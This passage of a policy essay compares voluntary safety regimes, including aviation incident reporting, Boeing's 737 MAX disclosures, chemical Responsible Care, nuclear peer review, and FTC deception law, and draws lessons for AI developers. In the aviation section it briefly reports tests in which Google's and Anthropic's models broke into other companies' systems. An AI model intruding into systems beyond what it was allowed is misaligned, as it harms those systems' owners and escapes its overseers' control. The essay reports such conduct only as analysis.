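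In March 2026 the Fed and two other regulators withdrew the 2023 proposal and published three new ones. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomed them in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports that by 1 December the Fed was preparing to finalise the rules, and that Bowman said this would help banks plan.

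The banks avoided the 2023 increase, but their campaign was only one possible reason. Two of the Fed's governors had opposed the proposal from the start, and the 2024 election changed who was in charge. The campaign probably mattered most earlier that year, when Barr softened his own plan. The delay itself also helped the banks, because for more than three years they did not have to hold the extra capital that regulators had considered necessary after SVB.

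## Aircraft makers and airlines: shared safety data, delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike banks, which prefer to keep their weaknesses from competitors, American airlines meet twice a year to tell each other about theirs, and nearly all of them add records of their own incidents to a shared database. Flying has become far safer during the decades they have done this. Boeing took part in some of the same work, but it withheld facts about its 737 MAX from the regulator. Between the plane's two crashes, which killed 346 people in total, Boeing assured the public that the plane was safe.

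### How pilots report their own mistakes

In late 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and nearly hit a mountain. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and crashed, killing all 92 people on board. TWA's pilots had not been warned about the United incident. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says United had shared it only within the company. According to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, United reported it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

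The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975. It still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but the space agency NASA has run it since 1976 so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics can also file reports.

If a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs to the wrong altitude and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if she acted deliberately, if the case involves a crime or an accident, if it shows that she isn't competent to fly, or if the FAA has found another violation against her in the past five years.

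Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot with questions. NASA returns the strip with her name on it to her as proof that she reported, and destroys the original report. It publishes many of the reports in a database, with names removed.

By the end of 2023 NASA had received almost 2.07 million reports, including 106,087 that year. NASA cannot order anyone to act, but it had sent 7,436 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, or about one for every 280 reports. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather.

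The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because it also rises when people become more willing to report. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based on these reports alone.

### Sharing between airlines

FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes similar programmes that the FAA began with the airlines in the late 1990s. Employees can report mistakes without punishment, and airlines can disclose their own violations. In 2017 a crew that had landed on a taxiway by mistake reported seeing only the taxiway lights, and investigators found that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. Pilots who feared punishment might have said less, and another crew could have made the same mistake. The FAA still punishes recklessness and can shut down an airline that will not follow the rules.

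A shared database combines these reports with other safety data. By 2018 it covered 46 airlines and other operators that together accounted for 99 percent of US airline operations. Airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and government agencies founded the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. Its members use the shared data to choose safety measures by consensus, and airlines adopt the measures voluntarily.

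For example, airliners carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Reports showed that it sometimes went off when there was no danger, so pilots were learning to ignore it. The team worked out what caused the false alarms and recommended two changes. Pilots then reported fewer false alarms. No single airline would have had enough data to see the pattern so clearly.

These programmes are only partly voluntary. FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that the team identified, and can inspect the airline more often if it has not. Since March 2018, every scheduled US airline has also had to run a formal system for finding and reducing its own risks.

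### How much safer the programmes made flying

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team set out to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years, and reported a fall of 83 percent. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the fall to the team's measures, while the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

Flying was already becoming safer before the team existed. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has roughly halved every decade for five decades. ScienceBlog's *Airline safety continues to improve, new MIT study shows* reports a worldwide rate of one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

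If the American risk had only followed this trend, a risk of 100 in 1998 would have fallen to 50 by 2008, but it fell to 17. The programmes may have contributed substantially to the difference, but the difference does not prove that they did. Fatal airline crashes in the United States are so rare that one more or one fewer changes the figures a lot, and American airlines may have improved faster for other reasons, such as newer planes. Individual fixes are better evidence, because the team could compare the number of false alarms before and after its changes.

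Airlines also have an unwritten convention against advertising themselves as safer than their rivals. This makes commercial sense because safety advertisements remind people that planes crash, and one accident would make the claim embarrassing. The convention also makes sharing easier, because an airline can admit a near miss to a competitor without worrying that it will appear in the competitor's advertisements. The drawback is that an airline wins few extra customers by being careful, so passengers depend on the regulator to keep standards up. AI companies have no such convention. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, which gives its rivals a reason to publicise its failures.

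### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Aircraft makers deal with the FAA mainly through delegated certification. The Boeing employees who approve parts of a plane legally represent the FAA, while Boeing pays their salaries. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a blog post that supports the system, estimates that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers.

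That position can be difficult. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest. Of the representatives who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

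Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. The committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements are open to that objection, but its most important evidence is Boeing's own emails, minutes and test records.

### What Boeing told the FAA about its software

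Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus, the A320neo. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily.

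Boeing marketed the 737 MAX as an update that would need little extra pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore stood to lose money if MCAS looked new or dangerous.

The committee traced what happened to several such facts:

- **2012.** A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing's representatives told the FAA.
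- **2013.** Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. If they emphasised that it was new, their minutes warned, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan.
- **2015.** A representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design.
- **March 2016.** Boeing managers approved a more powerful MCAS that worked at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not know about the change until after the first crash.

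The committee could not establish whether Boeing coordinated the two decisions in March 2016. It also acknowledged that the law did not require Boeing to disclose the simulator result, and that in some cases Boeing's representatives broke no rule by staying silent. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate, since two planes of a compliant model had crashed within five months.

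The FAA also did not ask enough questions. Its offices did not share what they knew about MCAS, and its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, including over lightning protection on the 787.

### Lobbying for more delegation

Meanwhile, Boeing was lobbying for the FAA to delegate more work. In October 2019 the New York Times reported that the company had helped win provisions in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 that let manufacturers challenge the regulator in safety disputes and made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work. The industry argued that delegation freed the FAA's few engineers to focus on the most important risks.

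President Trump signed the law on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash. It cannot have caused the failures in the MAX's certification, which the FAA had completed in March 2017. It does show that Boeing was asking Congress to trust its engineers further, at a time when the company was withholding from the FAA a test result that would have weakened its case.

### Two crashes and the assurances between them

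On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. Another crew had survived the same fault on the previous day's flight because a third pilot in the cockpit knew what to do.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS only after this crash. A month after the crash, the company issued a press release that its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had edited and approved. According to the SEC (2022), the American securities regulator, the release picked out facts from an Indonesian report that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance. It called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". It did not mention that Boeing's own safety review had already concluded that MCAS was an "airplane safety issue", or that the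 company had begun to redesign it.

A bank that admits to trouble can start a run. Boeing had no similar excuse for staying quiet, because a frank warning would have made its planes safer by alerting pilots. The company risked losing orders if it gave one.

The FAA knew about the danger too. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. American pilots had also complained through NASA's voluntary reporting system, but those reports could not ground a plane. The Dallas Morning News later found reports of unexpected nose-down movements, though these may have had another cause. One captain had written that the flight manual was dangerously inadequate.

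On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor fault, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. Six weeks after the crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that there had been "no surprise or gap" in the certification process. The SEC found that he already had information calling this into question. Boeing removed him that December.

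### The securities order of 2022

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC found them negligent, meaning they had not taken reasonable care over what they said, which is less serious than deliberate fraud.

The order punished Boeing for misleading investors, and the SEC set up a fund to compensate them rather than the victims' families. In this case, securities law let a regulator punish a false assurance to the public without proving that it had caused a crash. The $200 million penalty was less than one day's sales for Boeing, whose 2018 revenue was about $101 billion. The order came nearly four years after the first misleading statement and long after both crashes.

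### The reform law and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without pilot input. This requirement is meant to cover information like the simulator result that Boeing could lawfully withhold in 2012. The FAA must also now approve the people who represent it inside a company, and managers may not interfere with their work.

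The law also gave manufacturers until the end of 2022 to get new airliners approved without a modern crew alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner family without one, and the House committee thought such a system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. Boeing could not get its largest model, the MAX 10, approved in time, so it asked Congress to lift the deadline. It argued that pilots who switch between versions of the MAX are safer if the cockpits match. Congress agreed but required Boeing to make other improvements, including better information about the plane's angle in the air.

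The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) calls it the first airliner certified to the full extent of the 2020 law. This is true of the law as Congress amended it at Boeing's request.

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel in the factory for a repair, that four bolts were missing when the plane left, and that Boeing had no record of the removal. This was a manufacturing failure, whereas MCAS had been a failure of design and disclosure.

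The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. In September 2025 it also proposed a fine of $3.1 million for several violations, including interference with the independence of safety officials, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The FAA said that a Boeing employee had pressed one of its representatives to sign off a plane so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the representative had found that the plane did not meet the standards. The reform law had not removed the pressure that the 2016 survey revealed, though this time the regulator found out. The production limit almost certainly cost Boeing far more than the fine, which was a small fraction of the price of one plane.

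### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. About 70 percent of the money was compensation for airlines. The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024, two days after the door panel blew off. In May 2024 the department found Boeing in breach, according to the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

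Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, under the new Trump administration, prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea and offered another agreement:

| What Boeing agreed to pay for in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compliance, safety and quality programmes | $455 million |
| Additional compensation for victims' families | $444.5 million |
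| Fine | $243.6 million |

O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused to reconsider in May.

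Prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026). They had some reason to worry, because the only person they ever tried over the MAX, Boeing's former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, was acquitted in 2022. But Boeing had agreed to plead guilty, so the government gave up a conviction it could probably have won without a trial. In August 2026 a court also dismissed a shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

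### How much authority Boeing has regained

The FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's delegated powers. After the crashes it took back the final check on each finished MAX, which confirms that the plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly:

| Period | Who issued the final certificate for each new MAX |
|---|---|
| Until November 2019 | Boeing's authorised staff |
| November 2019 to September 2025 | FAA inspectors |
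| September 2025 to July 2026 | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks |
| Since 20 July 2026 | Boeing's authorised staff |

FAA officials had tried to return this power in August 2023, but the door-panel accident ended the attempt. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had acted without objective criteria and while problems in 737 inspections were increasing.

The FAA had better grounds for delegation in 2026. Boeing and the agency had issued certificates in alternate weeks for eight months, and inspections found comparable quality whichever of them did so, according to the FAA (2026). This was a sensible test, but Boeing's staff knew the regulator was comparing them with its own inspectors, and they may relax when it stops. The test also covered only whether factories build planes to the approved design. MCAS was part of that design, so a final inspection would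 not have caught its flaws.

Boeing still can't approve a new model such as the MAX 10 on its own, and the FAA continues to inspect its factories. By October 2026 Boeing was building up to 47 MAX planes a month and planned to reach 52 in late 2027. It has to pass an FAA audit before it delivers planes from a new production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

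### Why sharing worked and delegation failed

Boeing is listed as a member of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, so the company's character alone can't explain why one arrangement worked and the other failed. Boeing's incentives differed between the two. A better ground-proximity alarm helps every airline without giving any of them an advantage. But a full account of MCAS might have led to simulator training and delays while Airbus was selling a competing plane.

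A pilot who reports her own mistake gains protection from punishment, and her report goes to an agency that neither employs her nor enforces the rules, but a Boeing representative who reported a design fault risked angering the company that paid him. When representatives did raise concerns about MCAS, the concerns stayed inside Boeing. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside audits of AI developers partly because companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework".

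The FAA could ground both airlines and aircraft, so legal power probably doesn't explain much of the difference between the two cases. The agency had a steady supply of data on the airlines, and its inspectors followed up on it. But it lacked the crucial facts about the MAX, and after the first crash it hesitated to act on the facts it did have.

Voluntary reporting is also best at finding small mistakes that many people make. A runway marking that confuses pilots will produce dozens of reports before anyone dies, but a design fault known to only a few engineers may produce none until the plane is in service.

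AI developers already have incidents that would suit confidential reporting, such as the tests in which Google's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems. But NASA can protect a pilot who reports an incident by removing her name, because there are hundreds of thousands of other pilots. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so readers could often guess which company had sent a report.

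## How voluntary pledges have fared over time in other industries

The American chemical industry's promise to clean up is one of the few voluntary pledges with a record as detailed as the airlines' incident reports, because federal law already required chemical factories to report how much of each toxic substance they released. Researchers could therefore compare companies that made the promise with those that did not.

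### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

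The programme left much to its members, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

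King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each substance by how poisonous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products. If such plants typically released 100 units and one released 130, it counted as dirty for its type, even if a larger plant released far more.

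Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but Responsible Care members did not improve faster than other companies, and in the simplest comparisons they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept about the same pace.

The lack of benefit is better established than the apparent harm. Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left. But this test relied only on the few companies that joined late or left early, because the founders' membership never changed. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier.

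Later estimates, covering about 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001, were less favourable to the programme on pollution but more favourable on accidents. Plants whose owners had joined released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Yet membership seems to have prevented accidents, about 0.7 a year per 100 plants by one method and about 3 by another. The companies' interests may explain the difference, because an explosion wrecks the company's plant and injures its workers, while people living downwind bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

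### Adding outside auditors

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. By then, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so membership no longer set a company apart, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Criticism probably contributed to the decision too. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the association replied that it had replaced the old codes and introduced outside checks on security.

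The audits began in 2005, and every member had to complete them by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the audits had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

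This challenges the expectation that outside checks make companies keep their promises. One explanation is that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not that it had reduced its emissions, so a polluting plant with well-kept procedures could pass. The audits also came after the law had become stricter, which may have left less for a voluntary programme to improve. Illinois's audits of AI developers have a similar weakness because they mostly check developers against their own frameworks.

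Responsible Care did help its members in another way. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry had set up its self-regulatory programme. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making members' plants cleaner. King and Lenox had warned of this possibility. A trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of them, whereas fishermen who agree to limit their catch have to protect the actual fish.

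### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that runs a reactor joined. The institute's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

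Each company had a strong reason to care how the others ran their plants. Another serious accident at any plant could have led the government to close reactors nationwide, and the companies couldn't have used them for anything else. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged in his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, that the institute had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

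Chemical companies also had a shared reputation, so that can't be the whole explanation. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out that there were fewer nuclear companies and that regulation limited competition between them. Nuclear executives who ignored their peers also risked action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses reactors. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member's plant. The commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered the plant to shut down.

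The evidence that the institute made plants safer is weaker than the evidence on chemicals. Every operator belonged, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and the commission was tightening its own rules at the same time. The institute's reports are also confidential. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither the institute nor the commission had noticed.

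Like nuclear power, AI has few leading companies, and an accident caused by any one of them could bring strict rules on all of them. But AI developers compete for the same customers, while most nuclear operators in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so they could teach each other how to run reactors safely without losing business.

### The tobacco companies' promise of 1954

In January 1954, after new research had linked smoking to lung cancer, most of the large American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to cooperate with public health authorities and to pay for research into smoking and health.

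The tobacco companies did pay for research, for more than 40 years. But in 2006, ruling in the federal government's civil case against them, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the research programme was part of a long scheme to deceive the public, which she traced back to the meetings that produced the Frank Statement. The companies had treated the link between smoking and disease as an open question long after their own scientists and executives had accepted it. An appeals court upheld her main findings in 2009.

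Anyone who checked each promise in the Frank Statement would have recorded the one about research as kept. The tobacco companies broke the much vaguer promise to put health first, but outsiders could prove this only after lawsuits and leaks in the 1990s exposed internal documents. Paying for research helped the companies break that promise, because they could answer each new finding by saying more study was needed.

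Cigarette makers already knew the answer to the question they claimed to be studying. AI companies' argument that the science of testing is too young for strict rules may sound similar, but nobody has shown that they too already know the answer, and Anthropic has published results that embarrassed it.

### Online privacy programmes that disappeared

When American politicians were considering laws to protect people's personal data online in the late 1990s, companies offered to regulate themselves instead. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a World Privacy Forum report, reviewed the programmes of 1997 to 2007, including the Individual Reference Services Group, for companies that sold information about people, and the Network Advertising Initiative, for online advertisers. Most of the programmes that industry had set up by itself had ended by 2011. Dixon said that such efforts had repeatedly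 "faded after regulatory threats fade".

The timing fits her explanation. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked Congress for an online privacy law. In October 2001 its new chairman said he would not seek one, and Congress did not pass a general law in those years. But many internet companies were failing or cutting their spending after the stock market crash of 2000, so some programmes might have closed anyway. The World Privacy Forum campaigns for stronger privacy protection, so its account of which programmes closed is more reliable than its explanation of why.

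Programmes for children's websites had legal backing. A 1998 US law required these sites to protect children's data and let them comply by joining an industry programme that the Federal Trade Commission had approved. These programmes lasted longer, since a website that left still had to obey the law.

### What became of climate targets for 2020

Climate targets let researchers follow many promises to their deadline. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies that had set a target to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used the companies' own reports to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

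| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release | Companies with media coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Stopped reporting on it | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A success rate of 61 percent is respectable, but the figure for missed targets is misleadingly low because it leaves out companies that stopped reporting on their targets. Among those that had promised to cut their total emissions, 63 percent would have missed the target, based on the emissions they disclosed. If that share applied to all 320 companies that stopped reporting, about 290 companies in total, or 28 percent of the whole sample, failed to reach their targets. Some of the 320 weren't hiding a failure but had replaced the target with a more ambitious one for a later year. The pandemic doesn't explain the lack of reporting, because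 only 15 percent of these 320 companies stopped in 2020.

Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in the share prices, media coverage or environmental ratings of companies that missed their targets, even though companies' ratings and the tone of their media coverage had improved when they first announced targets.

All three companies whose missed targets reached the news had admitted the failures in their own reports. Shares in two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, then did 4 to 6 percent worse than expected over about two weeks, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a company may do better to stop mentioning a target than to admit missing it. Targets also disappeared more often in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure, perhaps because openly missing one harms a company more there.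 AI companies have mostly rewritten their safety frameworks in public, which they may regret if critics punish announced changes more than quiet ones.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with support from the United Nations. Its members promised to bring their lending and investments into line with net zero emissions by 2050, meaning that removals from the air would balance any remaining greenhouse gas emissions. They also promised to set targets for 2030 or earlier. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

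Joining the Net-Zero Banking Alliance made little difference to banks' lending. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared members with other banks, using the European Central Bank's confidential loan records. Members did not cut lending to the industries they had prioritized for reducing emissions any more than other banks did, and the estimates rule out a relative cut of more than 2.6 percent. Nor did members lend more to renewable power projects.

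Companies that borrowed from the alliance's member banks became no more likely to set a climate target or reduce their emissions, although bankers often argue that they can do more good by keeping a polluting customer and pressing it to change. The banks' own environmental ratings improved substantially after they joined. The study covers only the alliance's first years, so some banks may have been planning to act closer to 2030.

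Banks began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law (Jessop, 2025), so belonging had become risky. The remaining members voted to close the alliance, and it ceased operations in October 2025. Its guidance is still available, and UNEP FI, the UN body that hosted the alliance, says almost 150 banks have used it to set more than 500 targets.

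The closure probably changed lending very little, because membership had little effect on it. But it removed a body that could expel banks for failing to report their progress. Climate targets remain common outside banking. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) found that 84 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, though many of the targets were at risk.

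### Who joins voluntary schemes

Companies choose whether to join a scheme, so those that join may have differed from the rest from the start. This selection effect can make a scheme look better or worse than it is. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses adverse selection, in which poor performers join to benefit from the other members' reputation. King and Lenox found signs of this in Responsible Care, whose members were dirtier than other companies in their industry. By contrast, firms with climate targets for 2020 were more valuable and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP.

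Suppose members of a scheme emit 100 units before joining and 80 afterwards, while non-members go from 60 to 48 over the same period. Both groups cut their emissions by 20 percent, so the scheme seems to have achieved nothing. A critic could still say that members pollute far more than non-members, and a supporter could cite the members' 20 percent cut, but neither fact shows whether the scheme made a difference.

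Comparing how members and non-members change over time removes the effect of any constant difference between them, such as a difference in the age of their factories. The comparison can still mislead if companies join when they were about to change anyway. Researchers therefore match each member with a similar non-member, or look for something that affects the decision to join but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Vidovic and colleagues took the second approach for plants in Responsible Care, using the characteristics of the same company's other plants.

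*Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) covers nearly 2,000 large companies. The number promising net zero emissions by around the middle of the century rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024. Companies that made the promise already managed climate issues better than the rest, and some of the improvements in planning seen after the announcement had begun shortly before it. After allowing for such differences, the study found no large or immediate fall in emissions, though its results are consistent with a gradual one.

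Several findings hold up after researchers allow for selection. The new audits had no measurable effect on chemical companies' emissions, and the banking alliance did not reduce its members' lending to polluters. The fall in chemical accidents also holds up, but its size depends heavily on the method. King and Lenox's finding that members cleaned up more slowly is less certain. The counts of 2020 climate targets record what companies reported, but can't show whether they would have cut their emissions without a target.

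Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that they arose only in industries the public considered dangerous or untrustworthy. When industries are compared, a poor safety record in one with a code may therefore be the reason for the code rather than a result of it.

### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories that had promised to look for their own violations of environmental law and report them. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. This complicates the model in which a company weighs the cost of a promise against the expected penalty. Inspections seem to support companies that want to comply, while a direct threat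 may produce promises meant mainly to make the threat go away, as seems to have happened with the privacy programmes.

Reviews of other schemes give mixed results. Vidovic and colleagues list studies that reach opposite conclusions about the 33/50 Program, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to reduce their releases of certain toxic chemicals. A programme for ski resorts did not improve its members' environmental performance. The results are better for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. The two most systematic studies in the review found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones.

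The chemical industry modelled its own audits on ISO 14001, but surprisingly they had no measurable effect. Part of the reason may be that a plant that volunteers for ISO 14001 has probably decided to improve, whereas every member of the chemical association had to accept audits or leave.

Andrew King concludes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes have clear, impartial evaluation and some way of disciplining members, such as pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The nuclear institute had both. Even such programmes may have the least effect where the public needs them most. Short and Toffel found that factories with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves.

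## When a company can be held legally to its safety statements

An AI company that makes a false statement about safety may break consumer protection or securities law, even if the statement was voluntary. By contrast, a chemical company that ignored Responsible Care risked, at worst, expulsion from its trade association. California's SB 53 also makes some safety statements compulsory for AI companies.

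### What counts as deceiving consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. Under its 1983 policy statement, it must show three things to prove deception:

- The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people.
- It was likely to mislead even consumers who behaved reasonably.
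- The matter was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one that no outsider has tested. The claim is false, customers have no reason to doubt it, and a hospital might buy the product because of it. A statement such as "We care deeply about safety" is much harder to challenge, because nobody can say what the company would have to do to make it false.

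The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Google accepted such an order in 2011 over its privacy practices. A year later it paid $22.5 million, then a record, after the FTC accused it of violating the privacy of people who used Apple's Safari browser (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the Network Advertising Initiative's voluntary code. A company can therefore get into legal trouble for falsely claiming to follow a voluntary code, though in Google's case the earlier order had banned such claims.

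The FTC might be able to enforce parts of the White House accord in the same way, even though Trump called it only morally binding. Its easiest case would be against a company that falsely announced it had hired an outside auditor. A company that missed the deadline would be harder to pursue, because a broken promise is deceptive mainly if the company never intended to keep it or had no good reason to think it could. The FTC would also have to show that the accord mattered to customers. A line in the accord, quoted by Crowell & Moring, helps a little because it refers to developing technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public".

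The FTC would also have to be willing to bring the case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the government's AI task force, so he is well placed to learn whether the companies comply. But he may not want to embarrass the president's scheme.

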